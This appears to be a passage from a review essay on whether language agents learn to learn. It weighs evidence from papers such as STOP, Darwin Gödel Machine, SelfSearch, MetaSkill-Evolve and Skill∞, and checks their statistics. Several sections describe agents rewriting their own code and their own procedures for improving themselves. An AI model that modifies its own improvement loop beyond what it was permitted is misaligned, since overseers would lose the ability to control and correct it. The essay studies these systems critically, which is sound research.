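*Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (Shalev, Ding and Jamnik, 2026) describes a set-up that gives an agent new tasks in each round, so it can't succeed by remembering the answer, as it could if it retried the same task. One model, the actor, attempts three or five tasks of the same kind. Another, the reflector, reads the records of those attempts and rewrites the actor's instructions. The actor then gets new tasks of that kind, and the cycle repeats. The researchers built the set-up with MetaGym, a software library they released for such experiments.

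During training, the reflector writes several versions of the instructions, and the frozen actor replays the old tasks with each one. The reflector becomes more likely to write versions that lead to more successes. Replaying old tasks could favour advice that fits only those tasks, so the prompt instructs the reflector to write for future ones. Both models are Qwen2.5-7B, and the reflector trains in either ALFWorld or MiniHack, a collection of small dungeon tasks. Each cell in the table gives the success rate, in per cent, on kinds of task absent from training, first with the untrained reflector and then with the trained one.

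| Unseen kind of task | Three tasks at a time | Five tasks at a time |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld: cool an object | 42.4, 49.2 | 38.8, 48.0 |
| ALFWorld: place two objects | 34.6, 42.5 | 28.3, 41.2 |
| MiniHack: cross a dark room | 48.4, 51.9 | 42.8, 48.1 |
| MiniHack: read an item | 34.7, 38.4 | 32.2, 40.0 |
| MiniHack: put on an item | 26.6, 30.0 | 22.8, 34.1 |
| MiniHack: zap a wand | 18.8, 14.1 | 23.1, 27.8 |

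Training helped in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was zapping a wand with three tasks at a time, and Shalev and colleagues suggest that such a hard task needs more examples. All the figures are somewhat too high, because the same tasks were used to choose the best of ten sets of instructions and to score it. The comparison between the two reflectors is still useful, since both were scored this way.

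Reflectors trained only on MiniHack had mixed results when they wrote instructions for ALFWorld. The one trained with five tasks at a time beat the untrained reflector on four of the six household task types. The one trained with three did worse than the untrained reflector on all six, and the actor's success rate on cleaning tasks was 39.6% with it, compared with 56.7% with the untrained one. Training a model to learn from one kind of experience can therefore make it worse at learning from another.

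The paper also argues that the reflectors kept improving their instructions beyond the four turns they had in training, but the percentages it cites are not evidence of this. Between 32.5% and 55% of the best instructions appeared after the fourth turn. If all ten turns were equally good, about 60% would appear there, because six of the turns came after the fourth.

In *Connect the Dots*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) designed a game that an agent cannot master by memorising a solution. The agent must cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, using four keys marked A to D. Each new environment assigns the keys to the four directions at random. The agent solves several maps in the same environment and updates a short note after each one, so a good note records what the keys do. Each attempt and each update earns credit for results on later maps. For example, if the agent fails the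 first of three maps and solves the other two, the first attempt earns the average of all three results (0, 1 and 1), or 0.67.

Before training, Qwen3-8B solved about 18% of maps without a note, and 28% when the map was the fourth in its environment. After training, it solved 45% and 76%. The gain from earlier experience therefore grew from 10 percentage points to 31. Some of that growth may come from better navigation, because knowing what the keys do helps an agent more if it can plan a safe route. Telling the untrained model what the keys do would show how much of the growth comes from navigation.

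*MetaEvo* (Ren, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write better lessons about its mistakes in mathematics and reasoning. For each question, the model and the stronger DeepSeek-R1 each write a lesson, and training makes the model more likely to write lessons like DeepSeek-R1's. The trained model did better than the original on all five benchmarks when it could consult its own lessons. But despite the "meta" in the method's name, training never measures whether a lesson leads to a later success. The method is closer to distillation than to LaMer because it relies on the assumption that the stronger model's lessons are better.

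### Have these agents learned to learn?

The case for saying so depends on how much agents gain from experience, not on how high they score. Before LaMer's training, two more attempts with notes raised Qwen3-4B's success on Minesweeper by 4.3 points, and after it they raised it by 30.3. Variety between attempts may explain part of that increase, but it cannot explain ORBIT's rising success in the third episode of unfamiliar games. Meta-TTL isolates the adaptation rule most clearly, because its two versions use the same player and advising model and differ only in the text of the rule. Together, these results are good evidence for the third of the four claims distinguished earlier, that an agent can carry an adaptation rule it learned from many tasks. LaMer, ORBIT and Meta-TTL also meet Hospedales and colleagues' requirement of an explicit outer objective.

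One objection is that the test tasks resemble the training tasks, so the agents may only have learned to recognise a familiar type of problem. This suspicion is reasonable when agents that practised heating objects are tested on cooling them, but weaker for the maze. In the frozen lake, recognition and learning are hard to separate, because there are only 24 ways to assign four keys to four directions, and an agent that has seen them all in training only has to work out which one it is facing.

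A rule can work only on familiar problems and still be a way of learning, as the biologist's failure on the island showed. The limit can be severe, as when the reflector trained on MiniHack made agents worse at household tasks.

Another objection is that developers do the meta-learning, because they choose the tasks and the reward, run the outer loop and decide when to stop. The results therefore don't show whether an agent would improve its learning if left alone. But an agent can still learn how to learn under developers' direction, just as a pupil can learn good study habits from a teacher.

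The objection that the adaptation rule is fixed during use has no similar answer. LaMer's agent starts each new board with the same weights and an empty memory, and Meta-TTL freezes the meta-prompt before the tests begin. Both therefore behave like the invented agent A and do not support the fourth claim, that an agent improves its own adaptation rule during use. Changing LaMer's rule would take another round of training. Meta-TTL's rule is a text file, however, so an agent with permission to edit it could in principle try a revised version on its next few games and keep the revision if it helped the agent learn those games faster.

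## Agents that change their own way of improving

Meta-TTL's rule for learning is a text file, but its developers froze it before testing the agent. Other designs let an agent rewrite its own procedure for improving. Such an agent could support the strongest of the four claims, that it improves its own adaptation rule while in use. For this claim to hold, the agent's own experience must change the rule, and the changed rule must produce better improvements than the old one would have.

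A reader can often check the first part by comparing two versions of a file. Checking the second part requires an experiment like the one proposed earlier with the advice folders, in which some copies of an agent use the old rule and others use the new one to practise the same new tasks.

Many of these papers mention recursive self-improvement, which also requires the new rule to be better at improving rules. A new reflection prompt could help an agent write better notes without making it any better at revising the prompt itself.

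### The argument against fixed loops

In *Position*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue, without reporting an experiment, that agents cannot keep improving across many kinds of task unless they control their own learning. They divide this control into three components. *Metacognitive knowledge* is what a learner knows about its own abilities, the task and the available ways of learning. *Metacognitive planning* is deciding what to learn and how. *Metacognitive evaluation* is checking whether the learning is working and changing the plan if it is not. An athlete taking up a new sport uses all three when she works out which skills she lacks, plans her drills and hires a coach once practising alone stops helping.

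Each component is intrinsic if the agent performs it and extrinsic if a mechanism designed by people does. In STaR (2022), a model trains on its own solutions that reached the correct answer. Its developers supplied the problems, the test of success and the training method, so nearly all the control is extrinsic. Voyager, the Minecraft agent, tracks what it can do and picks its own next goal, but it never reconsiders how it acquires skills.

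Liu and van der Schaar expect fixed loops to fail when the task or the agent changes. STaR, for example, needs problems with known answers, so it cannot start on a task that has none. A loop that suits a weak agent may also not suit a strong one. If the loop relies on the agent to check its own answers, it stalls once the agent gets better at producing answers than at checking them.

The first point is convincing for STaR but weaker for loops with more general steps, such as reflecting on a failure, which an agent can do in almost any task. The second point describes a real limit, but letting the agent rewrite its loop may not remove it, because an agent that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones will probably also struggle to tell good changes to its loop from bad ones. The paper's best evidence is that Voyager outperformed a version that followed an expert-designed curriculum. This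 supports letting agents choose what to learn, but Voyager did not change its own learning method.

People also have to write the first version of any such agent, so it is unclear when the agent itself is in control. Liu and van der Schaar judge this by who makes the decisions during learning, regardless of who wrote the original code. By that standard, people and the agent share control in each of the systems below.

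### Improvers that rewrite themselves

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built an early version with a language model. An improver *I* is a program that takes a solution *s* to some problem and a scoring function *u*, and calls the model to find a better solution:

s′ = I(u, s)

The first improver simply asks the model for several new solutions and returns the one with the highest score. But an improver is also a program, so it can work on its own code. For this, it needs a score for improvers, and Zelikman and colleagues used the average score of the solutions an improver produces on a set of problems. If *û* is that average, each new improver comes from the one before:

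Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁)

GPT-4 added search methods such as genetic algorithms to the improver, and average scores rose over the first rounds, but they fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. The researchers then compared one of the better improvers from the GPT-4 runs with the original improver on five new problems, starting both from the same solutions. The rewritten improver averaged 62.0% and the original 40.8%, although the gains ranged from 1.5 to 54 percentage points across problems.

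This comparison is unusually well controlled because both improvers had the same solutions to improve. But it covers only one rewritten improver and five small programming problems. It also does not test whether the new improver is better at rewriting itself, and Zelikman and colleagues note that an improver can be better at other problems without being better at rewriting itself. They do not call STOP full recursive self-improvement, since the model's weights never change.

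*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a whole coding agent. The system keeps an archive of agents, which starts with one. In each of 80 rounds, it picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent adds a feature to its own code based on its past results, and the new version joins the archive if it can still edit code. Success on SWE-bench, a benchmark of bugs in real software, rose from 20% to 50% without any change to the underlying model.

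Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that scores higher on coding tasks is also better at modifying itself, since modifying itself is a coding task. This is plausible, but repairing other people's programs does not require an agent to judge which new feature would help it. More direct evidence is that the system did better than a version in which the original agent made every modification, so the newer agents seem to have been better at producing further agents. The rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents stayed as the researchers had written them.

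### Instructions for improving instructions

In *MetaSkill-Evolve* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a language model revises both a written skill for doing a task and five files of instructions for improving that skill. The files cover how to diagnose a failure, which earlier cases to consult, how many new versions to try, what edit to propose and how to carry it out. The skill can change in every round, and after every second round the model follows the same five steps to rewrite the files themselves.

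The system develops several branches, each with its own skill and its own five files. To judge a branch's instructions for improvement, it measures how much they improve the skill:

P = average of (score of a new version − score of its parent)

In a made-up case, one branch's skill scores 50%, and its new versions score 54%, 51% and 48%, so P is 1 point. Another branch's skill scores 45%, and its new versions score 50%, 49% and 48%, so P is 4 points. The second branch has a worse skill but a better way of improving it. The system considers both the skill's score and P when it chooses which branch to develop next.

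P is the right kind of measure for the strongest claim because it separates skill from the ability to improve. But a lucky score for the parent makes good instructions look bad, and P tends to fall as scores approach the maximum.

### SelfSearch: learning from earlier self-edits

These systems all need tasks and scores to guide the changes. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) uses neither. An agent edits a copy of its own code, and the edited copy then makes the next edit. During the search, the agent sees no benchmark tasks and instead reads complete records of earlier editing sessions, including the reasoning, the tool calls and what went wrong.

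Two lines of agents run in parallel for ten generations, and each line reads both records from the previous generation. The researchers instruct one line to look for missing abilities and the other to improve how the agent changes course when evidence contradicts its plan. The agent cannot change these instructions, the model or the program that runs it.

The search with GPT-5.6 shows how an agent's experience of self-editing can change how later agents edit themselves. In the sixth generation, an agent in one line wrote a tool for reading the long session records. An agent in the other line copied the tool and found that it could still return too much text at once, so the next version limited the total output. By the tenth generation, the tool could filter a record and show each result beside the call that produced it. The two final agents did not use the tool on any of 269 coding tasks.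 Agents used it only for self-editing, so the change in how they improved was more than a side effect of becoming better programmers.

This is good evidence for the first part of the strongest claim. The final agents also did better on average than the original in all six combinations of two model families and three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, one of the GPT agents solved 55.1% of tasks, compared with 43.8% for the original. But ten rounds of editing could produce such gains even if the agent never got better at editing.

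### The fixed-improver test

To separate these possibilities, Yang and colleagues repeated the search with a fixed improver, the original agent, which made every edit in all ten generations. It still read the session records and worked on the latest version of the code, so useful changes could accumulate. The only difference was that it could not use those changes in its own editing. If self-editing makes an agent a better editor, the normal search should end with better agents than the fixed-improver search.

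Comparison with a fixed improver is decisive for the strongest claim, that the improver itself has improved, because both searches have the same number of rounds, the same kind of records and the same opportunity to build on earlier edits. The frozen control described in the section on noise shows only whether the agent has improved at all.

The researchers tested the final agents on 120 tasks from SWE-bench. The table gives the average success of the two lines, in per cent:

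| Agent | GPT-5.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, before any search | 75.0 | 81.7 |
| After a search with the original agent as editor | 74.6 | 83.8 |
| After the normal search | 76.2 | 86.7 |

With GPT-5.6, the two agents from the normal search solved 183 out of a possible 240 tasks and the two from the fixed improver solved 179, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. With DeepSeek, the totals were 208 and 201, a difference of 2.9 points.

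If every result were independent, the standard error of such a difference would be

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/240 + p₂(1 − p₂)/240)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. This gives 3.9 points for GPT-5.6 and 3.2 for DeepSeek. That is too pessimistic, because all the agents attempted the same 120 tasks, and tasks that are easy or hard for everyone do not add noise to the difference. A better estimate depends on how often two agents get different results on the same task. Yang and colleagues report how many tasks the original agent and each evolved agent both solved, which implies that they differed on 11 or 12 of the 120, or about 10%. If agents from the two kinds of search differ equally often, the standard error is

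√(0.10/240) ≈ 2.0 points

The two gaps are then 0.8 and 1.4 standard errors. Combining them gives an average advantage of 2.3 points with a standard error of 1.4, so a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 11% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 5.1 points, which includes both no benefit and a benefit larger than the total gain in either search.

Even this interval is too narrow, because each condition had only one search per model family. A second search could make different edits and end with much better or worse agents. If agents from separate searches varied as much as those in the Terminal-Bench experiments described earlier, reliably detecting a 2.9-point gap would take about 30 searches of each kind, and detecting a 1.7-point gap would take about 90.

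With GPT-5.6, there was also hardly any progress on these tasks to explain. The normal search ended with three more successes out of 240 than the original agent would have had. In one of the two lines, the fixed improver produced the better agent, by one task. The DeepSeek result is more encouraging, since the normal search raised the gain over the original agent from 2.1 points to 5.0. It would be worth repeating, but it is too uncertain to show that the agent had become a better improver.

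### Comparable tests in other systems

MetaSkill-Evolve includes a similar comparison, between the full system and a version in which the skill evolves but the five instruction files stay fixed. On OfficeQA, a set of questions about documents, the full system scored 55.3% and the fixed-instruction version scored 48.9%. The scores were 45.3% and 37.2% on SealQA, which requires searching for information, and 94.2% and 92.3% on ALFWorld. All the ALFWorld scores are multiples of 1/52, so the difference on ALFWorld is probably one task.

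The larger gaps are also uncertain. When Wang and colleagues ran the full system for six rounds instead of five, it did no better than the system with fixed instructions on OfficeQA (48.9%) and worse on ALFWorld (90.4%). It kept most of its advantage only on SealQA, where it scored 44.1%. According to its description, the system with fixed instructions also could try only one new version per round, compared with up to three for the full system, and could not consult other branches. Part of the gap could therefore come from the full system having more attempts or more examples.

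Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to the ideal one in *Skill∞*. They stored the procedure for improving skills as a skill too. An agent followed this procedure to improve skills for several practice tasks, looked for places where it led to poor decisions, and rewrote the procedure.

One change concerned ties, where a new version scores no better than the old one. The first procedure let the agent accept a tie if the edit addressed a failure it had diagnosed. Under this rule, the agent accepted two edits in a row to a skill for exporting 3D scenes, although the scene kept failing the same check. It then rewrote the rule to require that the record of the new attempt show progress on the failure itself. On 83 further tasks, an agent with the rewritten procedure accepted 54% of ties, compared with 83% for an agent with the first procedure.

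For each of those 83 tasks, the researchers used both procedures to improve the same basic skill, with the same model and the same limit on new versions. Skills from the rewritten procedure succeeded in 60.7% of attempts (252 of 415, at five attempts per task), compared with 55.9% (232 of 415) for skills from the first one. If all attempts were independent, the standard error of this 4.8-point gap would be about 3.4 points, so the gap would be 1.4 standard errors. The true standard error could be smaller because both procedures were tested on the same tasks, or larger because all five attempts at a task use the same skill, so one lucky edit can improve all five results.

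The gain was also uneven. Successes rose by 24 on the 28 tasks in software engineering, media and mathematics, and fell by four on the other 55 tasks. The 3D export task seems to be both a practice task and one of the 83, though it could account for at most 1.2 points of the gap.

Tao and colleagues call the method recursive, but the recursion was short. The first rewrite raised the procedure's score on the practice tasks from 0.55 to 0.83. The second tied, and the agent did not adopt the last two. The procedure then stayed the same for all 83 tasks. Like Meta-TTL's rule, it came from earlier practice, although here the agent used the procedure to rewrite the procedure itself.

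The table brings the tests together. All figures are percentages, and those for STOP are averages over the five new problems.

| Test | Original improver | Changed improver |
|---|---|---|
| STOP, new programming problems | 40.8 | 62.0 |
| MetaSkill-Evolve, OfficeQA | 48.9 | 55.3 |
| MetaSkill-Evolve, SealQA | 37.2 | 45.3 |
| MetaSkill-Evolve, ALFWorld | 92.3 | 94.2 |
| SelfSearch, GPT-5.6 | 74.6 | 76.2 |
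| SelfSearch, DeepSeek V4 | 83.8 | 86.7 |
| Skill∞, 83 tasks | 55.9 | 60.7 |

The changed improver did better in all seven tests. If the changes made no difference, it would do better in seven out of seven independent tests less than 1% of the time. But these tests are not independent, since five of them come from two systems, and researchers are more likely to publish a design whose central feature appears to work. The results make it plausible that an agent can improve its way of improving, but they are weak evidence of how large the effect is. The largest gain comes from STOP, whose first improver was deliberately simple and so left the most room for improvement.

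### When a failure has nothing to teach

*The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (Hu, 2026), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, found no such benefit. Hu studied agents that attempt each task only once, as they often would in real use. Hu started from Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), in which a model called the optimizer maintains a "playbook" of advice for the agent. The optimizer normally starts afresh after each task, but Hu gave it a lasting memory of its own so that it could learn to write better advice.

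One of the two versions also practised beforehand on tasks it could retry. Neither reliably did better than ordinary ACE on AppWorld, a benchmark of similar tasks that reuse the same interfaces. In an experiment with a smaller model, the optimizer with a memory wrote a much longer playbook and the agent did worse, possibly because the optimizer kept adding advice without removing any.

ACE itself did not consistently help on Toolathlon, a harder and more varied benchmark. To find out why agents failed there, Hu built an automated process that examined the benchmark's internal files and the records of the agents' attempts, and used it to audit 74 tasks. The process reported a problem with the benchmark for all 74 tasks, and for 35 of them it also reported a mistake by the agent that the evidence supported. Hu chose these tasks because agents often failed them, so the audit does not show how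 common such problems are across Toolathlon.

In the other 39 tasks, the audit found no mistake by the agent, so an agent that looked for one might have written a false lesson, as the web agents did when a grading program rejected "$0.00". Faulty tests do more harm to an agent that also revises its adaptation rule. It has to judge the rule by whether later attempts succeed, so a faulty test can make a good rule look bad as well as produce a bad lesson. An improver with a memory might need more accurate feedback than an ordinary agent before its memory becomes useful.

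### AI that improves how other models are trained

An AI can also improve how other models learn without improving how it learns itself. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B to suggest changes to the training of small language models, such as a different architecture or a different algorithm for updating the weights. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, turns each suggestion into code. A small model then trains from scratch with that code, and the suggestion succeeds if the model predicts text better than one trained in the standard way.

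Reinforcement learning needs far more feedback than such experiments can practically provide. The researchers estimate that testing 25,600 suggestions, at 45 hours of processor time each, would take more than a million hours. They therefore had GPT-6 Sol predict the result of each suggestion from records of real experiments, and used its predictions to calculate rewards. They ran only 200 real experiments, half before training and half during it, to test the suggestions the predictor rated highest.

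In a version without these checks, the predictor forecast that a harmful change to the training of a model called NanoChat would help, and the share of NanoChat suggestions that used this change rose from 30% to 79%. In the version with checks, the predictor received the real result, and the share fell to 8%.

On new training problems, the original Qwen model's suggestions made ordinary language models worse by an average of 0.0079 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error. After training, its suggestions improved the models by 0.0171, compared with 0.0065 for suggestions from GPT-6 Sol. The trained Qwen model also outperformed GPT-6 Sol on a family of models that the researchers had left out of its training, so it had learned more than a list of changes that suit particular models. Lin and colleagues tested single suggestions, not whole research projects.

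In this experiment, Qwen3.8-27B learned the task of improving other models' training. This makes it part of an outer loop for those models, which learn better because of its suggestions but did not discover the changes themselves. Qwen's own way of learning stayed the same throughout, because Lin and colleagues designed its reinforcement learning and none of the suggestions applied to it. The strongest claim about learning to learn would require Qwen to find a change that made its own later training more effective.

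#### Better at choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments in AI research. In each of eight tasks, a model gets a research problem and up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. The model decides what to try and interprets the results, but a separate agent, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. The researchers recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

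The main measure is a compute multiplier:

multiplier = processor time the expert needs ÷ processor time the model needs

for the same score. A model that takes 20 hours to reach what the expert reached in 40 has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Among the leading models at each date, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025 (1.7 to 5.0 months), compared with every 14 months before.

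Improvement in the quality of the final results has not sped up in the same way. Relative to the expert's result, quality has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period since 2023. The two measures can diverge because progress on a research problem usually slows over time. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that is 11% ahead throughout reaches 1.0 after 20 hours and about 1.11 after 40. It is twice as efficient, but its final result is only 11% better.

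The tasks also have quick, clear scores, which much real research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Another model classified 540 of the models' final submissions. It classified many as new combinations of known methods and some as modifications of them, but none as having a component that was new to the literature. None of the human experts' submissions had such a component either.

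Each point on the three-month doubling trend is a different model, so the trend does not show how a single agent learns. Within a run, a model does learn from its experiments. In 43% of the runs with Claude Fable 5.1, the model still improved its chosen solution after 30 hours of processor time, compared with 21% of the runs with GPT-5. But the model carries nothing into the next run, which starts with the same weights and the same way of choosing experiments.

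The improvement between releases comes from the companies that develop the models, including their staff, data, computers and existing AI systems. Such a company could be learning to learn in the strongest sense if its models help it develop better models faster. TasteVal does not test this, because it does not measure how much earlier models contributed to later ones. A test could compare a laboratory that kept using last year's models in its research, the equivalent of a fixed improver, with a similar laboratory that used each new model as soon as it was ready.
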